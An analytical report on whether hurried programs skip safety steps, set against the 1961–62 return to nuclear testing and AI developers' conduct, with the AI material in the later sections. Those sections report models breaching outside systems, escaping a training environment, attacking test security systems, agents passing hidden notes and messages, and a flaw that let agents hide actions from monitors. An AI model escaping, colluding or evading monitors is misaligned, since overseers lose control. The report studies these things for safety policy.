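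Unhurried programs also have accidents. In March 1980 a rocket exploded during fueling at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and killed 48 people. The rocket was being prepared for a routine satellite launch, and its type had flown for 16 years with only one failure in flight. That September a technician servicing a Titan II missile in Arkansas dropped a socket that punctured a fuel tank, causing an explosion that killed one person. The US Navy, by contrast, rushed its Polaris program without a disaster like the R-16's, putting the first Polaris missile submarine on patrol in 1960, about three years earlier than it had first planned.

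A fair comparison would start with a list of programs chosen without looking at their accidents. Researchers would measure the time pressure on each program, then compare accidents per hour worked, missile fueled or reactor operated. They would also need to match programs by technology, country and period, since hurried programs often use newer and more dangerous technology. The Manhattan Project's injury statistics allow a rough comparison of this kind, in which the hurried program looks safer, but they leave out harm to the public. Abiin and colleagues interpret one accident in depth, so their study can't show how often programs under similar pressure avoid accidents.

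No such comparison seems to exist for weapons programs, but researchers have studied deadlines this way in other fields. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues at Harvard compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a legal deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for the deadline group. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs were withdrawn. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. In 2017, the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates at American workplaces were 5 to 15 percent higher when a company met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers under pressure for results had cut back on safety.

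Both studies suggest that pressure increases risk, and their comparison groups make them better evidence of this than a list of disasters. But regulators facing an ordinary deadline and managers trying to meet a profit target are in a very different position from a government rebuilding its most important weapons program, so the size of the effect may not carry over at all.

Another way around the selection problem is to count omitted precautions directly, whether or not anyone was hurt. This count would include the emergency-capability bombs, which caused no known accident, but not Castle Bravo's excess yield. The method needs internal records that give reasons as well as results. Sandia's history remained secret for years after the bombs had left the stockpile, so the public is unlikely to have comparable records from an AI program during the race.

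## The return to nuclear testing in 1961 after a moratorium

The closest historical parallel to a reconstitution race began on September 1, 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb, ending a 34-month moratorium it had kept with the United States and Britain. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. The fullest account of the American restart is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). William Ogle, a physicist who ran tests for the Los Alamos laboratory before and after the moratorium, interviewed more than 70 participants. He and the four colleagues who finished the book after his death all belonged to the testing program. The book is therefore better evidence of delays and technical failures than of dangers the testers ignored.

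### A pause without inspectors

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 31 while negotiators in Geneva worked on a treaty. Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to the pause, and Soviet tests continued until November 3, after which both sides stopped. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the United States formally withdrew its commitment at the end of 1959 but promised to give notice before any test. A few days later, Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the West did. Neither side had inspectors in the other's country, so the moratorium was weaker than the restraint agreements proposed for AI.

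Suspicion grew as the talks dragged on. Edward Teller claimed publicly that the Soviet Union had been testing underground all along. In August 1961, a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that secret Soviet tests were feasible, but that there was no evidence whether any had taken place. The panel saw no urgent technical need for the United States to resume testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume anyway, and Americans favored resuming by more than two to one in a Gallup poll that July. France, which had not joined the pause, had tested four bombs in the Sahara by April 1961, and the Soviet negotiator warned that more French tests might force his country to respond.

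At the end of July, Khrushchev told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that he had held off so far. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev had announced the decision to resume testing at a meeting with scientists on July 10. If Sakharov was right, the Soviet Union prepared for at least seven weeks while it was still negotiating.

### What each side kept ready

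According to the foreword to Ogle's book, the Soviet series showed every sign of careful preparation. The United States counted 45 explosions in 65 days at the time. The largest, about 50 megatons by the Soviet figure, remains the most powerful human-made explosion. Although the series was hurried, the bomb's designers took at least one major precaution. They had planned for 100 megatons but replaced some of the uranium with lead, which lowered the yield and greatly reduced the fallout.

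The Americans were less ready. In Nevada they had about 20,000 feet of tunnels and four drilled holes, each 500 feet deep. The weapons laboratories had kept many experienced testers by giving them related work, such as nuclear rockets and the detection of underground explosions. But the United States had disbanded its organization for testing overseas and dismantled most of its Pacific test site.

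Fear of publicity slowed preparations. As late as August 1961, officials had not authorized new drilling in Nevada or ordered the special cable that the instruments needed, because reporters might notice. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, thought visible preparations would not harm the talks, since they would only show the Soviet Union that the United States was ready. The party that breaks an agreement can choose its date and prepare in secret, so the other side is more likely to restart in haste.

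### Pace and yield before and after

The table gives the usual modern counts of tests. Its yields are estimates by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation and cover all countries' atmospheric tests.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Total atmospheric yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 10 megatons |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 57 megatons |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | under 0.1 megatons (France) |
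| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 87 megatons |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 170 megatons |

The total yield of nuclear tests worldwide was three times as large in 1962 as in 1958, but nearly all of the increase came from Soviet tests. The main American test series in the Pacific released about 36 megatons in 1958 and 38 megatons in 1962.

The United States tested fastest before the moratorium. In the last seven weeks before the 1958 deadline, it carried out 37 tests in Nevada, about five a week. After it resumed testing in 1961, it averaged about two tests every three weeks through the end of the year. Testers were rushing in 1958 too, so that year is a poor baseline for unhurried work.

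### Leaks from the Nevada tunnels

On August 31, the day after the Soviet announcement, General Austin Betts, who directed the Atomic Energy Commission's military work, told the laboratories to aim for a first test on September 14. He added that meeting the schedule mattered more than the information the test would provide. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that his senior staff thought the procedure seemed insane. One later message described the early shot as more or less a sacrifice to allow time to prepare later experiments properly.

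On September 5, Kennedy promised that the resumed underground tests would cause no fallout (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The first test, Antler, took place in a tunnel on September 15 and opened Operation Nougat, the new underground series. The previous afternoon, a safety panel had judged the chance of measurable fallout outside the test site extremely small. Several minutes after the explosion, radioactive material began pouring out of the tunnel entrance and through the ground above. Livermore, the laboratory that had designed the test, lost almost all of the data from it. Officials announced that the explosion had "produced no fallout" (quoted in Realtime 1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*).

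Before Antler, planners had scheduled seven tests for that tunnel complex. Crews could clean only about 100 feet of tunnel a day, and each worker reached the radiation limit after about three days. Livermore's second test, on October 10, was in a different tunnel and also leaked. Los Alamos had better results in vertical holes filled with sand, where its first three tests, between September 16 and October 29, released only small amounts of gas.

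Los Alamos chose the depth of its holes with a rule:

minimum depth in feet = 475 × W^(1/3)

The burial rule required 475 feet of earth above a 1-kiloton device and 950 feet above an 8-kiloton device. It allowed for the force of the explosion, but gas could also escape sideways through a tunnel if the plugs failed. By March 1962, Livermore had concluded that the ground collapsing into the cavity after a test like Antler could send a shock wave along the tunnel and dislodge the plugs.

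Antler doesn't clearly meet the first criterion for a safety shortcut. Its planners knew a tunnel could leak, but the panel thought their precautions were adequate, and there is no record of anyone proposing a stronger plug and being overruled to save time. Ogle's editors blame the persistent trouble with underground methods partly on how little work was done on them during the 34-month moratorium. The testers might have avoided the leak if they had used that time differently, but that was not a precaution they skipped in September.

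The second leak is more suspicious, because by then everyone knew what had happened to the first tunnel. On September 20, Betts had told the laboratories that Kennedy was anxious for more speed, and had asked them to work as fast as they could. Livermore went ahead before it had published an explanation of the first failure. This would be a shortcut if its staff had wanted to wait and gave in to the schedule, but Ogle doesn't report that they did.

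Officials still took some precautions despite the pace. Los Alamos examined a tunnel site for one larger device and found 300 feet too little rock above it. The planning board decided not to use that site for a large shot. By February 1962 Betts was asking whether the staff needed a break, so that he could assure the Commission that fatigue would not make testing dangerous.

Earlier tests suggest that much of the leakage was due to underground testing itself rather than the rush to resume it. The first contained underground test, in 1957, released nothing, but two of the tunnel tests in October 1958 broke through to the surface. There were too few contained tests before the moratorium to calculate a useful accident rate. Leaks also continued long after the rush. In December 1970, after nine years of uninterrupted American underground testing, the Baneberry test sent a radioactive cloud thousands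 of feet into the air. The change to underground testing still made the public safer overall, because most of the earlier Nevada tests had released their fallout into the open air.

The first five tests of Operation Nougat provide a better comparison, since both laboratories were under the same pressure to work quickly. Both tunnel tests leaked badly, while none of the three in vertical holes did. This suggests that the method mattered more than the haste, although with more time Livermore might have learned that its method was worse.

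### Failed rockets at Johnston Island

Testing in the Pacific did not resume until Operation Dominic began on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet restart. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation DOMINIC I, 1962* (1983) lists 29 bombs dropped from aircraft, five high-altitude explosions, one Polaris missile test and one underwater test. The high-altitude tests used rockets launched from Johnston Island, about 800 miles southwest of Hawaii. The military wanted to learn how such explosions affected missiles, radar and radio.

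Most of these tests depended on Thor, a missile the Air Force had built to strike the Soviet Union from Britain. Only three of seven attempts with a live warhead produced the planned explosion.

| Date in 1962 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Bluegill | Controllers lost reliable tracking and destroyed the warhead |
| June 19 | Starfish | The missile broke up after 59 seconds and debris fell on the island |
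| July 8 | Starfish Prime | Success |
| July 25 | Bluegill Prime | The missile caught fire on the pad and a safety officer destroyed the warhead |
| October 15 | Bluegill Double Prime | The guidance failed and controllers destroyed the warhead |
| October 26 | Bluegill, fourth attempt | Success |
| November 1 | Kingfish | Success |

None of the failures caused a nuclear explosion, but they scattered plutonium, which is dangerous if inhaled. The Nautilus Institute's *Cleaning up Johnston Atoll* says the July fire caused the most serious contamination. The fire spread plutonium up to about 1,000 feet from the launch pad. Debris from an earlier failure had also carried plutonium to neighboring Sand Island, and in 2000 the US military was still surveying what remained.

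The controllers often gave up time and data for safety, despite strong pressure to finish. Kennedy wanted the series over by the end of June, and after the July fire he urged a crash effort. During the first Bluegill flight, one radar showed a normal path and another showed an alarming one. Ogle recommended destroying the warhead, although it might have been exactly on course. The team then spent about two weeks adding independent ways to track the next missile.

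Those tracking systems would also have been useful on the first flight, and the team could probably have had them ready earlier, since it set them up in two weeks. But this passes the third test only if someone left them out to save time, and Ogle's account doesn't show that. The Starfish missile, by contrast, failed because dummy warheads attached to its side had pulled hot exhaust gas back against its tail, which nobody seems to have foreseen.

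A change to the wind limits comes closer to a shortcut. On July 4 the missile's engineers stopped a launch because the wind changed too sharply with height. After talking with colleagues at home, they adopted new limits that would have allowed the launch early the next morning. They may have had good evidence that the old limits were too strict. But a team under pressure might also change a safety limit just after it has stopped a launch, and the success of Starfish Prime four days later doesn't show that the change was wise.

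The pre-moratorium record is too small to show how much haste was to blame. In August 1958 the United States launched two live warheads from Johnston Island on Redstone missiles. Both exploded, though one went off almost directly above the island instead of several miles away. If the four failures had fallen at random among all nine launches, both Redstones would still have escaped failure 28 percent of the time (5/9 × 4/8). Thor had also had trouble before the moratorium, failing in four of its first five launches in 1957.

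Dominic's aircraft crews worked in the same year, for the same task force and under the same political pressure as the rocket crews at Johnston Island. But they used a method the Americans already knew well, and they dropped 29 bombs without any accident like those at the island. Haste seems to have done most damage where the technique was new and a single fault could ruin a launch. However, rockets are riskier than aircraft even for experienced crews, so the comparison can't show how much haste added to the risk.

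### Starfish Prime and the satellites

Starfish Prime, the one successful launch that summer, did the widest damage. It released 1.4 megatons about 400 kilometers above the Pacific and threw electrons into space, where the Earth's magnetic field trapped them in a belt of radiation that lasted for years. The electrons gradually ruined solar cells and circuits, and about a third of the satellites in low orbit at the time eventually failed, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite. Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion, also failed early, although Soviet high-altitude tests that autumn added to its radiation dose.

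American scientists had shown in 1958 that a nuclear explosion could create an artificial radiation belt. Their test, Operation Argus, consisted of three small explosions high above the South Atlantic. Some astronomers protested before Starfish, but government advisers expected only a minor effect. Kennedy told reporters in May 1962 that James Van Allen, who had discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, didn't expect the test to affect them.

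Starfish Prime was about 800 times as powerful as each Argus explosion. A series of medium-sized tests would have given the advisers a much better basis for their forecast. They had the means to run one, and the military planned several smaller explosions later that summer, partly to answer questions that Starfish Prime had raised. If officials had considered such a series beforehand and rejected it because of the schedule, that would have been a clear shortcut. The available record suggests instead that the forecast was confident but wrong, as it was for the yield of Castle Bravo. There is no useful accident rate from before 1958 for comparison, because nobody had tested so large a weapon so high up.

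The moratorium may have made the jump larger, because without it the Americans might have tried intermediate explosions in 1959 and 1960. An AI developer that resumed with sixteen times its old compute and skipped the intermediate models would be taking a similar risk.

Officials learned from the damage. In September Kennedy canceled another high-altitude test, Urraca, partly because it might harm satellites, and postponed the remaining ones until the astronaut Walter Schirra had returned from orbit. Ogle rejected one proposed altitude for Kingfish because the flash might injure people's eyes in Hawaii. All three decisions, made during the rush to test, put other people's safety ahead of the schedule or the data.

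### What the pause did to the designers

Testing also revealed problems with weapons that the laboratories had designed or approved during the pause. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel in 1985 that the laboratory had certified some weapons without testing them because it trusted its calculations too much. When it tested them later, some of them didn't work. Thorn said his colleagues had completely failed to recognize how much they didn't know, and that the laboratory had lost many people from the weapons program.

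Thorn was arguing against a ban on testing, so he had reason to emphasize the failures. His examples concern whether weapons would work, not whether they were safe to handle. They still support Nora Belrose's warning that researchers who can't run experiments during a pause may come to believe ideas that are plausible but wrong.

### The readiness safeguards of 1963

The collapse of the moratorium left the Americans unwilling to rely on another informal pause. In November 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, their negotiator said the United States would not promise to stop testing until there was a treaty. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

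The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government accept four safeguards. It would continue a vigorous program of underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume the banned tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect tests by others. The third, known as Safeguard C, was a direct response to the return to testing in 1961.

Staying ready to resume atmospheric testing meant paying for a standing force. The Air Force provided several flying laboratories, B-52 bombers to drop test devices, and a fleet of aircraft to collect samples from the clouds. A special unit in New Mexico operated them and held regular exercises with laboratory staff. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, competing for money became harder. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support, and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard.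 Ogle's editors wrote ten years later that the military had lost its skill in running such tests.

Restarting unprepared was also expensive. In September 1961 Betts estimated that the first 15 underground tests would cost the Atomic Energy Commission $35 million and that work on the following year's program would cost another $38 million. During the moratorium, the money for new test sites had paid for tunnels instead of the vertical holes that later proved more useful.

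It is hard to say whether readiness would have made another restart safer, because the United States never resumed atmospheric testing. Readiness would have kept crews in practice, which probably helps. But Antler shows that ready crews aren't enough if nobody has worked on the likely accident. The American testers could fire a device within two weeks of the Soviet restart, but they couldn't reliably keep its radioactive gas underground. A government preparing for the collapse of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by keeping its training teams ready but neglecting evaluation and containment.

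Readiness didn't lead the United States to break the treaty, but the country had much less temptation to do so because it could still test underground. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made such tests routine and so helped the arms race to continue. Readiness may also have a political effect, because it keeps together experts who have an interest in resuming tests. In 1978 President Carter, who was seeking a ban on all tests, decided that any such ban must expire after a few years and allow small nuclear experiments in Nevada. Ogle was central to the events that led to this decision. His editors thought the decision reflected a lesson of the moratorium that the government had recalled only with great difficulty. A supporter of a permanent ban could see the decision as evidence that readiness weakens restraint.

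Rivals can also mistake readiness for an intention to cheat. When Khrushchev rejected a limited ban in September 1961, he complained that the West had been preparing for underground tests. Ramsey's argument, however, implies that visible preparation can deter cheating, because a rival that knows it will gain only two weeks has less reason to break an agreement. Readiness may therefore make a deliberate breakout less likely but a restart out of fear more likely. Keeping testers and safety equipment ready, with less emphasis on the means to resume development, might preserve some of the benefit while alarming the rival less.

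### Limits of the comparison

The moratorium lasted less than three years, and the laboratories stayed open throughout. Many of the people who restarted testing had done the same work in 1958. After ten or twenty years of a strict AI halt, far more of the original staff would have retired or changed careers. The end of the moratorium is therefore closer to the collapse of a short AI agreement, or of one like Plan A that keeps teams at work.

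Both countries also already had large nuclear arsenals, so if one delayed testing by a few weeks, it could lose some knowledge and prestige, but the other side was unlikely to win outright. Kennedy had room to wait because the American panel had found no urgent need to resume. A government that thought its rival could complete an AI takeoff within months would have less room, so the pressure to skip safety work could be much stronger than it was in 1961.

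Nuclear testing and AI development differ most in their possible accidents. Nuclear fallout spread around the world, and Starfish Prime damaged other countries' satellites, but radioactive material decays and a bomb can't make more bombs. After the Johnston Island fire, the Americans could halt launches for nearly three months, clean the pad and try again. A developer that lost control of an AI system able to copy itself to other computers might not get the chance to make repairs and try again.

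## How AI companies have treated safety work under pressure and after pauses

In 2026, after AI models attacked outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training, made repairs and resumed within days or weeks. These pauses were much easier tests than a reconstitution race would be, because staff and data centers stayed in place and no rival state was racing to overtake. They do provide figures for what safety work costs, which the race models have to assume. The companies' earlier conduct shows how they treated safety work when they were hurrying mainly to launch products.

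### Shorter tests before release

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had completed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model in about a week to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The case nearly meets all three tests for a safety shortcut, because employees blamed the compressed schedule on the launch date.

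The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers less time before releases. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week before its release in April 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had about three weeks with o3 and called its results preliminary. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster. That may be true of tests with a fixed set of tasks, but it is less convincing for abilities that took two months to find, because a search for a problem can't be automated until someone has thought of the problem.

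In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to an alignment team studying how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Outsiders would find it hard to detect that a research team was getting less than it needed, because no particular test would be missing.

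In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing suggests pressure from the launch, but Anthropic may simply have decided that the original standard was unrealistic.

### Promises that depend on rivals

By 2025 the leading companies had written policies on dangerous models that took less careful competitors into account. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption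 of safety measures might depend on what others did.

These clauses make some sense when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, protecting a second model of the same ability prevents little harm. The clauses make much less sense for loss of control, because every model that escapes adds to the danger, whatever rivals have released.

OpenAI's conditions would also be hard to apply after an agreement collapsed. They depend on the company being able to see what its rival has released and tell the public how it is responding. If the rival's best model were inside a secret state program, developers would have to rely on intelligence estimates, and their government might forbid them to announce anything.

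In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its safety policy that dropped its 2023 pledge to pause training more powerful models if it could not make its safeguards adequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It added that governments had not regulated as it had hoped, that evaluations often gave unclear answers, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

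The change is strong evidence about how promises hold up under pressure, though it wasn't a shortcut, because it didn't skip any safety step. After less than three years of commercial competition, a company whose founders were unusually worried about AI gave up its main commitment to stop. Its first argument for doing so would apply with more force if the competitor were a hostile state. However, the change didn't settle what Anthropic would do, since the company still delayed a major training run nine months later.

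### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

One of OpenAI's pauses involved a model designed to work on the same task for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company cut off access after the model failed during staff use in ways that existing tests had missed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before allowing restricted use again. The model was in a limited internal trial, so the pause did not delay a public launch.

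Another restart went badly. In early July, OpenAI repaired a fault and resumed its evaluations. Within days, models running with reduced safeguards breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Better monitoring might have caught the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called close reading of agents' logs a basic precaution. OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered most dangerous. It therefore knew of the precaution and could have applied it more widely. Nothing it has published shows that it limited monitoring to save time, and it may instead have misjudged which work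 was dangerous.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the repairs. Right after the breach, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behavior.

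The repairs included all three kinds of safety work. Security engineers isolated risky jobs from the internet and from each other, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced permanent access rights. Alignment researchers changed the training rewards to better discourage unsafe behavior and cheating. The company also began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

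In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used to run the models it covers. The company says the security work has caused "great cost and delays".

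The company was also preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI released Astra with a *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3, 27 days after the warning.

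In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports large improvements over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prohibited hacking requests in one set of tests, up from 59 percent for Sol. Testers also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. These are the company's own results in simulated settings. OpenAI also credits several long-running alignment projects for the improvements, so the 27 days were only the last stage. A crash program that had let such projects lapse could not expect the same improvement in four weeks.

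### Restarting without the internet

OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On September 20, a model found a way out of its closed training environment through a network configuration error, and the company paused frontier training again. It resumed on October 1, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

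By September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access during training with a stored copy of the web, where models could practice browsing. But it had kept connections to some outside services for measurement, record-keeping and identity checks, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that nearly all of these services had weaknesses. OpenAI found them by having teams of AI agents attack its own systems. The agents also found ways to escape isolated machines and pass hidden messages to one another, but they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI fixed flaws, tightened its network limits and reserved substantial compute for more of these attacks. Such limits matter most during training because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains,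 a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training.

The eleven-day halt also suggests that a developer can sometimes use compute to save time. Thousands of automated attacks can run at once, whereas a human team would need months to try as many. But a search that finds flaws does not show that none remain. The July and September breaches both came soon after OpenAI had made repairs and resumed work. The September breach was much less serious, because the model reached only an outside chatbot. Nobody appears to have known about the configuration error before the restart, so restarting with it in place does not meet the first test for a shortcut. A longer search in August might still have found the error.

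OpenAI also dropped the planned release of a nearly ready model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after it did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. A developer under commercial pressure can therefore act on a bad test result. But the stakes were different for OpenAI, which lost some weeks of sales and perhaps some customers, than for a state in a reconstitution race, which might fear losing control of its future.

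### What outside reviewers could check

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The main outside check was a trial review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices, where they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

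OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22. They also examined the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, before most of the summer's improvements. Their review is therefore good evidence that the old system had serious gaps, but it can't show whether the new one works.

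OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI wanted this control even though it had invited the reviewers and faced no enemy state. The reviewers expect future reviews to be more open.

A company may also find it hard to keep up the effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and that its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff have left. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said how long it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

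### Anthropic's two delays

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some of its advanced training the same summer, the second leading company to disclose such a step. It stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks and suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Because both companies slowed down within a few weeks of each other, neither lost as much ground as it would have by stopping alone. Their conduct is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would do if its main rival kept going.

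The second delay is more revealing because no accident forced it. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He calls this delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

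Anthropic used the pause to move engineers from capability research to safety, security and monitoring. Dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company also began to train sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

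Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm that the work is finished. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the author accepts that there was some delay. But the company released new models on November 9, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay. Anthropic therefore delayed future products while still selling current ones, and customers and investors gave it little reason to regret the decision, at least at first.

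Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He wants a law requiring every leading American developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would prevent American companies from gaining an advantage over more cautious American competitors, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

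### Which steps a crash program would cut first

Gan's equation gives a 6.5-month takeoff after a two-year pause, and monitoring would add fairly little to that. If a developer used all its compute to run models that needed monitoring, a 20 percent overhead would leave five sixths of the compute for the work itself. Research would slow by about 9 percent, because its pace depends on the square root of compute, and the takeoff would last about 7 months. The actual delay would probably be smaller, since not all computing needs this monitoring.

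If a developer trained four successively stronger models during the 28-week takeoff and waited 14 days after each, the waits would total 8 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 34 to 51 weeks, longer than the takeoff itself. In Gan's model, the strongest follower catches up with the leader in about five weeks after a two-year pause, so a single six-week delay could also use up the leader's advantage over that follower, though not over a weaker one.

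| Safety step | Cost in 2026 | Pressure to cut it in a crash program |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known security flaws | Days to weeks, with much work stopped | Low, because a rival could use the same flaws |
| Automated monitoring | About 20% of the compute it covers | Moderate, because managers can quietly narrow its coverage |
| Testing small runs before a large one | Weeks at OpenAI | High |
| Raising standards before pretraining | At least six weeks at Anthropic | High |
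| Waiting before using a new model for research | 14 days per model at Anthropic | High |
| Outside review | Three weeks, alongside other work | High, mainly because of secrecy |

A crash program would probably keep much of its security, since stolen weights would help its rival directly. It would also keep the alignment methods that make a model follow instructions, because a disobedient model is less useful. It would first cut waiting periods, including the time developers spend studying a smaller model before training a larger one and the time needed to change course after a bad result. These periods also give developers the best chance of noticing a model with hidden aims.

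Managers could weaken safety work by delaying it, even if they canceled none of it. When OpenAI rebuilt its research environment in August, many jobs had to wait for places in the new, more secure systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. A crash program could put capability research first instead. Its safety researchers would keep their positions and budgets but get results too late to affect the next model.

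### If a government ran the program

A government running its own program can pay for monitoring without worrying about profits and can order all its developers to stop together. If the United States combined its leading companies, the nearest rival would be Chinese. By Amodei's estimate, the combined program might lead by up to 6 to 12 months, compared with the few months that usually separate American companies. That would leave more room for a six-week delay, unless the failed agreement had already narrowed the gap.

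Official proposals give little sign that governments would use that room for safety. The congressional commission that called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI recommended long-term contracts for AI companies and top priority for their supplies, but neither measure concerned the safety of the resulting AI. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American military to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". It is not certain whether he meant the alignment of AI models or agreement among officials, but he clearly preferred speed. He also wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

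In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 people to about 45. He argued that this would remove duplicated work and save money, so the cut isn't proof of a shortcut. But the office checks whether weapons, including those that use AI, work as their makers claim, and the cut would leave fewer experienced testers for a crash program.

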